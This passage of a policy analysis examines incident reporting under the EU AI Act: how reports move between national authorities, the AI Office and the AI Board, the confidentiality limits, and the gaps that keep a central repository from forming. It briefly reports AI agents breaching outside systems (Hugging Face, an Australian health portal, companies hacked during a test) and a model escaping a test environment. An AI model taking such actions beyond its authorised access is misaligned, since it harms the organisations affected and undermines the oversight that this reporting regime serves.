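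But OpenAI was also the company best placed to confirm it. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reporting exists to produce information, so a law should not make the duty to report depend on facts that only an investigation can reveal. They make this point about the US state laws, but it applies to RubyGems too. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough, and OpenAI does not dispute that its agents used the registry. It is still uncertain whether they did anything harmful there, and the Code has no clear rule for that kind of doubt.

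An early report on RubyGems could have been valuable. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the public still needed to know, among other things, whether incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in had happened before. If the researchers are right, one had happened in May. Euractiv describes RubyGems as a recent discovery, so OpenAI may not have known about it in July. But counting from the researchers' publication on 11 September, the Code's five-day limit for reporting a serious breach would have ended on 16 September, and the AI Office still had no report on 18 September.

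Outsiders detected two of the four incidents. Hugging Face noticed its own breach, and independent researchers found the activity at RubyGems. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its records. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report and might have avoided the questions Anthropic now faces.

Companies have therefore gained little from being candid so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the Commission before going public, and they are the two companies it may open proceedings against. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. After one of OpenAI's agents breached a portal for Australian health statistics, OpenAI waited a month and then emailed the government's general public inbox.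 Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies that volunteer information would attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which act legal noted in the template, helps a little. The Commission does not appear to have said clearly whether the RubyGems and German-language website incidents were reportable. Doing so would probably help more, because other providers could then apply the same threshold.

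Requests for information partly solve the problem. When the AI Office asks how many incidents happened, a company cannot leave out those it considered minor unless the question allows it to. An incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine even if no report was due. The Office can compare the answer with the reports it received and, during investigations, interview company staff, as Fortune (2026) noted shortly before the Office's powers began. Checking the answers will be harder. An open letter summarised by Uuk complains that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

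But these questions came months after the incidents, and only after two companies had made headlines, which is too late for a hacked organisation that needs a warning.

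## How a report travels between authorities

When a market surveillance authority receives a serious incident report on a high-risk AI system, it must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission. If the incident infringed fundamental rights, it must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights. The AI Office has fewer duties to pass on the reports it receives, especially those about models. Market surveillance authorities have probably not passed on any reports under these rules yet, because lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

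### The first seven days

Article 73(8) of the AI Act, as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the market surveillance authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, as provided for in Article 19 of the EU's market surveillance law.

Article 19 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires authorities to withdraw or recall a product that presents a serious risk if nothing else would remove the risk, or else to prohibit its sale. An authority that finds no serious risk has no Article 19 measure to take, so the phrase "appropriate measures" presumably allows it to take none. Article 73(11) of the AI Act supports this reading, because it mentions incidents on which an authority has not acted.

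Suppose the German company from the earlier example reports on Friday 3 March 2028 that its CV-screening tool rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin. The authorities in Germany, France and Italy each have until 10 March to act. They may have to judge how serious the risk is before the company itself knows the cause, and they could reach different conclusions. The company might then have to withdraw the tool in France while employers in Italy keep using it. Article 74(11) allows joint investigations, supported by the AI Office, of systems that present a serious risk in several states, but authorities would struggle to organise one within a week.

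The seven-day deadline also conflicts with the company's right to be heard. Under Article 18 of the market surveillance regulation, a company normally gets at least ten working days to comment before an authority orders a measure. An authority can therefore meet the deadline only by relying on the exception for urgent cases. The exception should be easy to justify after a death, but it would be harder to justify for a hiring tool that had been biased for a year, since the company could ask why another week mattered.

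### Informing the bodies that protect fundamental rights

Under Article 73(7), an authority that receives a report of a rights infringement must inform the national bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. It must do so "upon receiving" the report, so it should not wait until its investigation ends.

The duty does not cover the other three harms. If a system that ranks emergency calls gives one call too low a priority and the caller dies, the provider may report only a death. The authority then does not have to tell the equality body. But the cause might be that the system ranks calls from certain neighbourhoods lower, a pattern an equality body would be well placed to recognise.

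Article 73(7) requires the market surveillance authority to inform these bodies, but not to forward the report. A body that wants the report can request it under Article 77, which the European Union rewrote in the Digital Omnibus. The body can now ask the authority for any information or documentation created or maintained under the Act that it needs for its mandate. The authority must grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer.

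Under the 2024 text, these bodies could use Article 77 to approach companies directly. The new procedure adds a step, although recital 36 confirms that they keep their powers under other laws. An equality body with few technical staff may benefit from having the market surveillance authority collect the documents. If the documents do not show whether there was an infringement, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the high-risk system.

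The two sides must also help each other. For example, an equality body that has received forty complaints about the same hiring tool could help the market surveillance authority judge the scale of the problem, which the provider may badly underestimate in its first report.

### Notifying the Commission through Safety Gate

Article 73(11) requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, "whether or not they have taken action on it". They must do this in accordance with Article 20 of the market surveillance regulation, which prescribes the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. That system is now called Safety Gate, and an ordinary alert has three stages:

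1. **Entry.** An authority that acts against a dangerous product describes the case, and its country's contact point for Safety Gate submits the alert. Article 20 requires all available details, in particular the product's identity, origin and supply chain, the risk, the national measure and its duration, and any voluntary action by the company.
2. **Check.** The Commission examines the alert and passes it to the other participating countries, which include Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Their authorities can read more of it than the public can.
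3. **Follow-up.** Authorities in those countries look for the product on their own markets, take measures if necessary and report back through the system.

The conditions in Article 20 fit Article 73(11) badly. Article 20 applies when an authority takes or plans a measure against a serious risk and believes that the reasons or effects go beyond its own country. It also covers voluntary measures by companies. If national authorities applied these conditions to AI incidents, they would not report many of the incidents in which nobody acted, and the words "whether or not they have taken action" would have almost no effect. The better reading is that Article 73(11) uses Article 20's notification channel without its conditions, so an authority would have to notify the Commission even of an incident that affected only one country and led to no measure.

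The law allows authorities to use Safety Gate to send alerts about discriminatory AI systems, because Article 79(1) of the AI Act counts risks to fundamental rights as product risks. But these alerts are hard to follow up in practice. If Germany sends an alert about a toy, an inspector in Portugal can look for that toy in shops. If the alert concerns a hiring tool, the inspector first has to find out which Portuguese employers use it and which version they have. Looking at the software won't reveal discrimination, so the inspector would also need data on rejected applicants or a way to test the tool.

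It would be useful for Safety Gate to include reports that led to no action, because the Commission could then notice patterns across countries. For example, authorities in three countries might each receive one report about the same AI system and decide that it does not justify a measure. But authorities normally treat a Safety Gate alert as a sign that another authority has found a product dangerous. If Safety Gate also carried unverified first reports, some authorities might restrict an AI system on suspicion alone, while others might start to ignore alerts.

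A separate type of notice that authorities could read without mistaking it for a warning would probably solve most of this, but the European Commission does not appear to have announced one. Its draft guidance describes the Commission's role in one unfinished line, "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System". The Commission may have meant to warn other authorities through Safety Gate or to build a new system.

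A notification to the Commission does not automatically reach the AI Office. Notifications arrive through Safety Gate, which is run by the Commission's department for justice and consumers, while the Office belongs to the department for digital policy. Because the Office is legally part of the Commission, the national authority has met its duty once the Commission receives the notice, and the two departments need their own arrangement for passing it on. Article 73(11) also requires only notice of the incident, not a copy of the provider's report. If the national authority sends a two-line summary, the Office may not learn which general-purpose model the system used.

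### Case files in ICSMS

The Information and Communication System for Market Surveillance (ICSMS) is a database that market surveillance authorities, customs and the Commission can use to store and share product cases. Like Safety Gate, it predates the AI Act, and the Commission does not seem to have published any AI-specific instructions for it.

Article 34(4) of the regulation requires an authority to make an entry when it has carried out an in-depth check of whether a product on the market complies with the law. The entry must include:

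- the measures it took and its test reports
- corrective action by the company
- readily available reports on injuries that the product caused
- any objections that other member states raised under the formal safeguard procedure.

An authority that reads an incident report and closes the file does not have to enter anything, because receiving a report is not an in-depth check. It may add information about its checks if it considers this useful.

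ICSMS is probably more useful than Safety Gate for incidents that an authority investigates. An Italian official who receives a report about a hiring tool could search the database, find that Germany has already tested the tool and ask for the results. But the list refers to injuries and has no equivalent for people who lost a job or a loan, and equality bodies do not have access to ICSMS. The regulation requires the Commission to connect ICSMS and Safety Gate so that authorities do not have to enter the same data twice.

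### When the problem crosses borders

Article 79 of the AI Act gives the other member states a firmer right to information, but only after an investigation. An authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority orders the operator to correct or withdraw it within at most 15 working days. If the authority considers that the non-compliance extends beyond its own country, it must inform the Commission and the other member states without undue delay of its findings and the action it has ordered.

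Suppose the company reports the incident on 3 March 2028 and the German authority finishes evaluating the CV-screening tool on 20 April. The authority must then inform all the other member states, including Spain, where employers may be using the tool without having noticed any bias. Spain could therefore hear of the incident almost seven weeks after the company reported it, unless the Commission had already forwarded a notice or the German authority had chosen to warn others earlier.

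If the company does not fix the tool in time, the German authority must restrict it provisionally and notify the Commission and the other states again. The second notification contains more detail, including the company's arguments. Other authorities must share any further information they have about the non-compliance. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other states have to take appropriate restrictive measures too. If someone objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

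If an incident involves a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, Article 82 requires the member state to inform the Commission and the other states immediately, whether or not the problem crosses a border. This duty does not apply if the authority finds neither non-compliance nor a continuing risk, so the other states may never learn of that incident except through the Commission.

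An authority can also ask its counterpart in another member state for information that it could not obtain itself. Under the market surveillance regulation, the other authority has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant to whether the product complies. This procedure helps only if the requesting authority already suspects a problem.

### High-risk reports that reach the AI Office first

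If the German company had built the tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would receive the report and pass the relevant information to the German authority. For a provider outside the EU, the Office informs the authority in the state where the provider's legal representative is located.

The authorities in France and Italy, where the tool also rejected applicants, have no equivalent right. Reports from employers may not fill this gap, because an employer may not realise that the software is biased.

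Article 75(1a) applies paragraphs 2 to 9 of Article 73 to these reports with the necessary changes. The seven-day deadline and the duty to inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights therefore also seem to bind the Office. The French equality body could hear about the tool from the Office while the French market surveillance authority hears nothing. Lawmakers surely did not intend this, and the Office could easily avoid it by informing every state where harm occurred.

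Paragraph 11 is not on the list. The Office is part of the Commission and so does not need to notify it, but the omission also means that the Office's own reports need not enter Safety Gate when it has taken no action.

National authorities learn more if the Office investigates. The Office must send the home authority copies of its information requests and tell that authority before inspecting a company's premises. It must also notify the authority responsible for each affected market before deciding to restrict or withdraw a system.

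### Reports on models

When a systemic-risk model is involved in a serious incident, Article 55 requires the provider to inform national authorities "as appropriate". The Act does not expressly require the AI Office to forward the provider's report to them. For example, when OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, the Office had no express duty to pass the report to member states where customers were affected.

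"As appropriate" most plausibly means that the provider should report to a national authority that can act on the incident. If a model's error led to discrimination through a hiring tool under French supervision, the French authority could order the toolmaker to correct the tool, so the provider should report the error to that authority. If thieves copy the model's weights from a data centre in the United States, it is much less clear which national market surveillance authority could help. The provider chooses which authority to report to, but it may not know which companies use its model for hiring.

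A national authority has two ways to obtain information about a model:

- **Access to information under Article 75(3).** An authority may be unable to finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the underlying model. If it has made all appropriate efforts, it can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.
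- **A request to use the Commission's powers under Article 88(2).** An authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers if this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own tasks. The Commission does not have to agree.

A Spanish authority might investigate a hiring tool whose maker blames the language model it bought from another company. If the model's developer refuses to answer questions, the authority can ask the Office for information under Article 75(3), which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged. The authority does not need to know that the developer has already reported a similar incident, because it can ask about the model in general. The Office could then use the incident report to answer. But the authority must already be investigating, so this procedure will not alert it to a problem it has never heard of.

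### The AI Board and the advisory bodies

The AI Board could spread information more widely, because every member state has a representative on it. According to the European Commission, the Board helps coordinate the national authorities that enforce the Act, and these authorities work together in its sub-groups. The Act requires one sub-group to deal with market surveillance and serve as the administrative cooperation group for AI. Authorities for toys or machinery already compare cases in groups of this kind. An official who wants to know whether colleagues have seen a similar failure would probably do best to ask there.

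The Act does not require anyone to send the Board each incident report. In its draft guidance, the European Commission notes only that Article 66(e) allows the Board to evaluate and review incident reporting. That provision covers opinions and recommendations on how the Act works as a whole, for which the Board needs overall figures more than individual reports. The Board has a more direct role if an incident leads the AI Office to evaluate a model, because the Office must consult the Board first.

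The Commission has discussed incidents with the Board at least twice. At its ninth meeting, on 17 September 2026, the Board discussed the Commission's enforcement work (The Watcher Post, *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity*, 2026). The agenda also included recent AI incidents and cooperation on market surveillance (Brinsa, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, 2026). The tenth meeting, on 18 November, included a stocktaking of technological developments, covering new capabilities, incidents, industrial uses and the automation of AI research (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). Member states also described their experience of appointing market surveillance authorities.

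Two days earlier, the Advisory Forum had discussed a stocktaking on the same topics and heard about the AI Office's enforcement work, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The Forum advises the Commission and the Board but is not an authority. It has five permanent members and 174 others from civil society, universities and industry, according to the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2026). Some members may compete with the companies that file reports. It seems likely that both bodies saw the same presentation, in which case it probably contained little confidential information. National representatives may therefore have learned little more about the incidents than newspapers had already reported.

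The Scientific Panel has become more involved in individual cases. It contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office also briefed the panel on its first enforcement actions on 23 November. The Commission has not said whether panel members may read the companies' replies or OpenAI's incident report.

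These meetings are too infrequent for urgent warnings. The Board met four times in 2026, and the European Commission expects the next meeting in early March. If a model escaped from a test in December, the AI Office would have to warn national authorities another way.

### What confidentiality rules allow

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. Article 55(3) extends this protection to information that model providers submit. Under Article 78(4), however, these rules do not affect the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. Confidentiality is therefore a poor reason for refusing to tell another EU authority about an incident. It mainly restricts what that authority may do with the information afterwards.

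There are tighter limits in some cases:

- **Police, border and asylum authorities.** Exchanges must not include sensitive operational data about their work. If disclosing confidential information about their biometric or other high-risk systems would endanger security, the recipient must first consult the national authority that supplied it and the deployer.
- **Requests for data.** Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess the risk and exercise their powers, and they must delete it when they no longer need it. This could make it difficult to keep detailed reports for later comparison.
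- **Countries outside the EU.** The Commission and member states may share confidential information with foreign regulators only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Watcher Post notes that Moldova attended the September Board meeting as an observer, so the Commission may have to be careful about what it presents in full session.
- **Other EU laws.** The AI Office may use information it collects with its investigative powers under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act. Recital 32 adds that information obtained under the AI Act can serve enforcement of the Digital Services Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

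The Article 75a limit could make it harder for an equality body to act on a discrimination incident. The body would want to use the evidence under equality law, but the AI Office may use what it found in an inspection only under the AI Act. The provider's original incident report arrives under Article 75, not Article 75a, so the Office could probably share it more freely than the results of its own investigation.

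### Who learns of a report

The table covers authorities and advisory bodies. "Must" refers to a legal duty, while the last column lists technical systems that already exist.

| Report | Who must hear of it | Who may hear of it | Who has no right to know | Existing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk system, sent to a national authority | The Commission. Rights bodies, if the incident infringed fundamental rights. Other member states, after a finding of cross-border non-compliance or of a risk from a compliant system | Other market surveillance authorities before such a finding. The AI Board and its sub-groups | The Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel | Safety Gate for notices and ICSMS for investigated cases, neither visibly adapted to AI |
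| High-risk system, sent to the AI Office | The authority in the provider's home state. Rights bodies, if the incident infringed fundamental rights. Authorities in markets where the Office plans to restrict the system | Authorities in other states where harm occurred. The AI Board | The Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel | No dedicated system publicly known |
| Systemic-risk model, sent to the AI Office | National authorities, but only "as appropriate" and from the provider. An authority with a valid Article 75(3) request must get relevant information about the model | Other national authorities, the AI Board and the Scientific Panel | The Advisory Forum | EU SEND for the provider's report, but no known system for sharing it further |

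## Whether the two channels form a central EU repository

The two channels do not form a central repository. National authorities keep the reports on high-risk systems, the AI Office keeps the reports on the most capable models, and no law requires anyone to combine them. But the Commission must be told of every incident reported through either channel, so it could build a repository without giving companies a new reporting duty.

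### Seven tests

Incident reports make products safer only if someone investigates and analyses them and companies make changes in response. Wei and Heim consider central repositories necessary for that analysis, and for transparency and accountability. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has called for a standardised classification system, and for voluntary and citizen reports alongside mandatory ones.

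A central repository needs at least the following seven things, and the EU arrangement fully provides none of them.

1. **Complete intake: no.** Article 73 mostly excludes medical devices, vehicles and older high-risk systems, and OpenAI did not formally report all of its known incidents in 2026. Reports from deployers and complaints from the public may fill some gaps. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most of these reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute.
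2. **A common format: partly.** The two EU forms share basic fields such as dates, harm and root cause. But the high-risk form is still a draft, and companies seem to describe causes in their own words. A search for "training data" would miss a company that wrote "unrepresentative sample".
3. **One store: no.** Each national authority keeps the reports it receives. It must notify the Commission of every serious incident, but a short notice is enough.
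4. **Search across cases: mostly no.** Market surveillance authorities can search ICSMS for products that a colleague has checked in depth. They cannot search all incident reports, and the AI Office's reports on models do not have to appear there.
5. **Joining of duplicate reports: no.** If a hiring tool fails because of its language model, the toolmaker, an employer and the model's developer may all send reports, and the EU has no common case number to connect them. A repository should link such reports rather than delete the extra ones. In the FAA's wildlife database, air traffic staff filed 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated other sources.
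6. **Analysis: possible, but not required.** The AI Office can compare the reports it holds, but the Act gives nobody the task of searching all reports for patterns. When the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, it estimated that the Office's new tasks would need 53 full-time staff. Those tasks were supervising more systems and running a test environment for companies.
7. **Lessons sent back: no.** Authorities can warn one another and the public, but they do not have to tell other developers what they have learned from an incident.

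The number of receiving authorities matters less than whether they use compatible formats. In US pesticide reporting, local, state and national systems form a chain. The lower levels of such a chain can filter out information that is of no wider use, but only if all levels use compatible formats. Wei and Heim's counterexample is US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, and the data is hard to combine. The EU already has such a chain for high-risk systems, but it has not specified what information the national authorities pass on.

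### Eudamed and the aviation repository

The EU has built central databases for incident reports before. Eudamed covers medical devices, and the European Central Repository holds reports of safety-related events (legally, "occurrences") in civil aviation.

| | Eudamed | European Central Repository |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and 2017/746 | Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, which strengthened a repository set up under 2007 rules |
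| Who enters incident reports | Manufacturers | National authorities and the EU's aviation safety agency, which receive them from airlines, pilots, air traffic controllers and others |
| Who can read them | National authorities and the Commission. Health professionals and the public get limited access | Aviation authorities and accident investigators. Airlines and other interested parties can request some information |
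| Reports held | No meaningful total yet, because the incident module does not appear to be compulsory | Well over a million |
| Time it took | Planned for 2020. Four of its six modules became compulsory in May 2026, but not the one for incidents | Four years from the 2003 directive to the rules for a central repository, and eight more until the stronger rules applied in November 2015 |

Eudamed is the better design for companies because a manufacturer would enter a report once, and the system would automatically send it to the authority of the country where the incident happened. With a similar system for AI, the German company with the biased hiring tool would file one report instead of three. The medical device law also requires the Commission to work with member states to monitor the data for trends that may reveal new risks, and it has a procedure for choosing one authority to coordinate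 when similar incidents occur in several countries. The AI Act has no equivalent monitoring requirement or coordination procedure for incident reports.

Nine years after lawmakers adopted the medical device rules, manufacturers still seem to send their incident reports to national authorities. If the Commission started building an AI repository in 2027 and took as long, the repository would be ready in 2036.

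The aviation model would be quicker to copy, because it keeps the national authorities as receivers. In aviation, these authorities store reports in their own databases and must transfer them to the central repository. For AI, the Commission and member states could agree that each Article 73(11) notice will include a copy of the report in a fixed format, and the AI Office could add the reports it receives on models. The confidentiality rules would allow this, though authorities must delete data they no longer need.

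Aviation also shows that reports collected in one place need to be complete and consistent. Data in the early repository were neither, so the 2014 regulation introduced mandatory fields, quality checks and a common method for classifying risk. Analysts from national authorities and the EU agency now examine the data together. AI incident reports will probably be harder to standardise. An engine failure means much the same thing in Portugal and Poland, but AI incidents range from a rejected job application to a cyberattack.

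### Existing databases and the Commission's plans

The European Commission does not appear to have built or announced a database or portal that would bring AI incident reports together. It mentioned no database when it opened its consultation on Article 73. Model providers submit their reports through EU SEND, which is a way to deliver documents. In its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission said that further "digital tools" were under preparation, but did not connect them with incident reports. It also described the single information platform on its AI Act Service Desk website, which offers companies guidelines, standards and information on national authorities.

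The EU database under Article 71 does not hold incident reports either. It is a register of high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III. Providers enter details such as the system's name, intended purpose, status and the countries where it is available. The status may show that a provider has recalled a system, but the database has no field for the incident that led to the recall. Article 66(e) also lists incident reports and the database as separate subjects on which the AI Board can advise.

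The register could still help officials link reports about the same system. Each registered system gets a number, and the draft incident form has a field for it. If all authorities included that number in their notices to the Commission, officials could quickly find every report about a particular hiring tool, for example. This would not work for AI systems in toys and lifts, which do not have to be registered, or for general-purpose models.

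### The ENISA entry point

The EU may soon simplify reporting under several other laws, but not under the AI Act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, companies would report cybersecurity and data incidents through a single entry point operated by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission's slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) list five laws it would cover: NIS2, DORA, the CER Directive, the General Data Protection Regulation and eIDAS, the law on electronic identification.

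The Commission argued that companies often have to report the same event to several authorities on different forms. In a study it cited, 82% of surveyed organisations had to notify more than one authority of a cybersecurity incident, and 21% had to notify five. The Commission thought these overlapping requirements might discourage reporting and made the data hard to compare. It conservatively estimated that the entry point would save companies about €41.5 million a year, counting only those covered by NIS2.

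Much of this reasoning applies to AI incidents too, yet the Commission published its separate template for model providers in the same month. If thieves copied a model's weights together with customers' personal data, the developer might have to file separate reports with the AI Office and a data protection authority. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, therefore asked lawmakers to include the AI Act.

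Even then, ENISA would have run more a shared entry point for reports than a repository. The Commission told member states that the same authorities would receive the reports and that their roles would not change. Companies would have saved time, but someone would still have had to compare the reports.

Several member states nevertheless opposed the plan. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* that they considered the system complex and feared for national security and the security of their information systems. Germany wrote in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026) that it had a unified position on the entry point with France, Italy and the Netherlands. A central repository of AI incident reports would probably meet the same objections, since attackers would also be interested in how a model escaped or how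 hackers circumvented its safeguards.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed on a negotiating position. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), they want an entry point in each member state instead of a single one for the EU, plus an information point at EU level. The June draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) has more detail, though member states may have changed it since:

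- ENISA would run the information point, which would help companies identify their duties and direct them to the right national entry point.
- Member states could decide whether to use their entry points to exchange incident information between authorities.
- Companies would start using the national entry points within 30 months of the law's entry into force, instead of the 18 months the Commission had proposed.
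- The same five laws would be covered. Lawmakers could add others later, so the AI Act could still join.

Negotiations will begin once the Parliament has its own position. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* names the industry and civil liberties committees as jointly responsible. EU leaders had asked for agreement on all pending simplification laws by the end of 2026, but the Parliament had no position in late October, so this law will probably be late. If it took effect in July 2027 and kept the 30-month period, companies might not have to use the entry points until January 2030.

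### What alignment with the OECD would add

The Commission wants its approach to match the OECD's common reporting framework, a voluntary set of 29 criteria for describing AI incidents, published in February 2025. The table compares the framework with the EU forms on four subjects.

| Subject | OECD framework | Draft high-risk form | Template for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that could have caused harm but did not | Included, as "AI hazards" | Not reportable | Only as background to a serious incident |
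| People affected | Types of people affected, such as workers or consumers | Estimated number of users | The person or group harmed |
| Industry | A separate criterion | Apparent only from the system's purpose | No separate item |
| The underlying model | A separate group of criteria | No field | The model involved |

Alignment would help most with classification. If authorities used the OECD's categories for industries and affected people, an official could search for all incidents that harmed job applicants, or compare European cases with those from Japan or Canada. The OECD also runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which finds incidents in news reports. The AI Office could compare the monitor with its own files to look for incidents that companies failed to report.

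The framework would not give the EU a central repository for reports or a duty to analyse them. It also would not make near misses reportable, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident determines what must be reported. Adding all 29 criteria to the forms would be a mistake, at least for the first report, because a company with two days to report a damaged power grid has more urgent work than classifying its business functions. The authority could add most of these categories later.

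### Should companies have to report more?

A good database cannot make up for gaps in what companies must report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that current rules in the EU and US states leave out too much. Kara finds that the EU rules require neither an independent external investigation of an incident nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

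Both findings seem right. The AI Office may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but it does not have to, and under Article 73 the provider investigates its own system. Voluntary investigations of the break-in at Hugging Face produced concrete lessons, but Kara notes that their limited scope left important questions open. Other developers could face the same failure without knowing how to prevent it.

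Kara recommends that policymakers:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- make it easier to identify whose agent caused an incident
- specify which data developers must preserve
- test "safe harbour" arrangements that encourage companies to report early and candidly
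- require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and ensure that the industry learns from them.

Covering internal use and testing would have the most immediate effect in the EU, where it would largely settle the dispute over whether the Act's research exemption covers an escape from a test. If agents had been easier to identify, Hugging Face would also have learned sooner whose agent had attacked it.

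The argument for including near misses is that they are so common. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. An authority that receives reports only of harmful events therefore misses most of the available evidence and gets the rest only after harm has occurred.

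The same numbers also support a narrower duty. Wei and Heim warn that if the threshold is too low, reports of doubtful value can overwhelm the system. This problem could be worse in AI than in hospitals, because AI companies run so many tests. If Anthropic had to report every run in which a model merely tried to do something forbidden, the AI Office might receive thousands of reports from one company. Companies would also file more duplicate reports, because an attempted cyberattack can fall under several laws. Engineers would spend time on forms while still trying to contain the problem.

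A broader reporting duty could also make companies less candid, because firms that fear lawsuits may keep fewer records. Kara's proposals on preserving data and on safe harbours are partly an answer to this.

Wei and Heim describe the best-known safe harbour, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the FAA, removes details that identify people, and has received more than two million reports since 1975. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The EU's aviation regulation also protects people who report honest mistakes. But when American railways copied the NASA system, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers might be just as reluctant, because they compete fiercely and have often refused to share technical details.

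Narrow duties also have a drawback, because companies can use the exceptions to avoid reporting. Some US states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The AI Act's research exemption could have a similar effect if a company can avoid reporting an escape by calling it a test.

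It seems best to extend the reporting duty to near misses for the most capable models but not for all high-risk systems. Few companies make such models, and lawmakers could limit the extension to a short list of events, such as a model leaving its test environment or gaining access to another company's systems. Thousands of smaller companies may provide high-risk systems, and their customers already have to warn the authorities of some risks before any harm occurs.

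Other near misses could go through a voluntary channel. The AI Office would be a poor choice to run it, because a company is unlikely to volunteer its mistakes to the body that can fine it.

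## What the public will see

Neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice requires anyone to publish a serious incident report or a summary of one. Reports go to authorities under Articles 55 and 73 of the Act and Commitment 9 of the Code. The lack of a publication requirement fits poorly with the Commission's stated aim of building public trust through transparency. The public may still learn of an incident from a product warning, a fine, a company's safety summary or a request for documents, but none of these is certain to follow a report.

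### What Article 78 keeps confidential

The confidentiality duty in *Article 78* protects five interests in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information.

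Much of an incident report can still be published because it touches none of these interests. The date of an accident and the kind of harm are rarely trade secrets, though the exact inputs that defeated a safeguard may well be sensitive. Companies have an incentive to treat both as confidential. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that firms can impede the Act's transparency duties by claiming that basic functions of a system are proprietary.

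Article 78 protects trade secrets, with exceptions taken from the EU's Trade Secrets Directive for journalism and for exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. Article 78(4) also leaves authorities free to issue warnings.

The article restricts people who obtain information while applying the Act. It does not stop a provider from publishing its own report or a hacked company from describing the attack.

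### Product warnings and Safety Gate

The EU's market surveillance law requires authorities to publish any information they consider relevant to protecting end users. They can also order a company to alert the people at risk. An authority that receives a report about a dangerous AI toy could therefore warn parents the same week. But authorities have wide discretion, and the law's focus on end users can leave out other people an AI system harms. For example, an authority could warn every employer that uses a biased hiring tool without telling any of the rejected applicants.

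The Commission publishes selected details of Safety Gate alerts on a public website, such as the product, the risk and the national measure. An AI case would normally appear there only if a national authority or the company had acted against a serious risk and the Commission had then made the alert public.

If an authority notifies the Commission of an incident but takes no action, the public would probably not see the case, even if the authority sends the notice through Safety Gate. The Safety Gate website is designed for physical products and hazards such as choking, burns and electric shocks, and the Commission does not appear to have adapted it to discrimination by software. Incidents involving general-purpose models have no obvious place there.

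### Yearly reports, decisions and fines

The yearly reports of market surveillance authorities will show the public little about serious incidents. Under Article 74(2), which the European Commission's *Article 74* page reproduces in its amended form, authorities report to the Commission on information relevant to competition law and on the use of prohibited AI practices, together with the measures taken. A serious incident would appear only if it also fell under one of these subjects, for example because it involved a banned form of social scoring. The provision does not require anyone to publish the reports.

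Member states must also report their fines to the Commission each year under Article 99(11), but again the article does not require publication. For model providers, the 2024 Act has no counterpart to Article 80 of the Digital Services Act, which requires the Commission to publish its main decisions against large platforms. The Commission would almost certainly announce a large fine anyway, and if the company appealed, the court's judgment would be public.

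Fines come long after the incident, and they don't reveal cases in which a company reported on time and fixed the problem. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fines or formal proceedings over an incident report.

### The summaries that model providers publish

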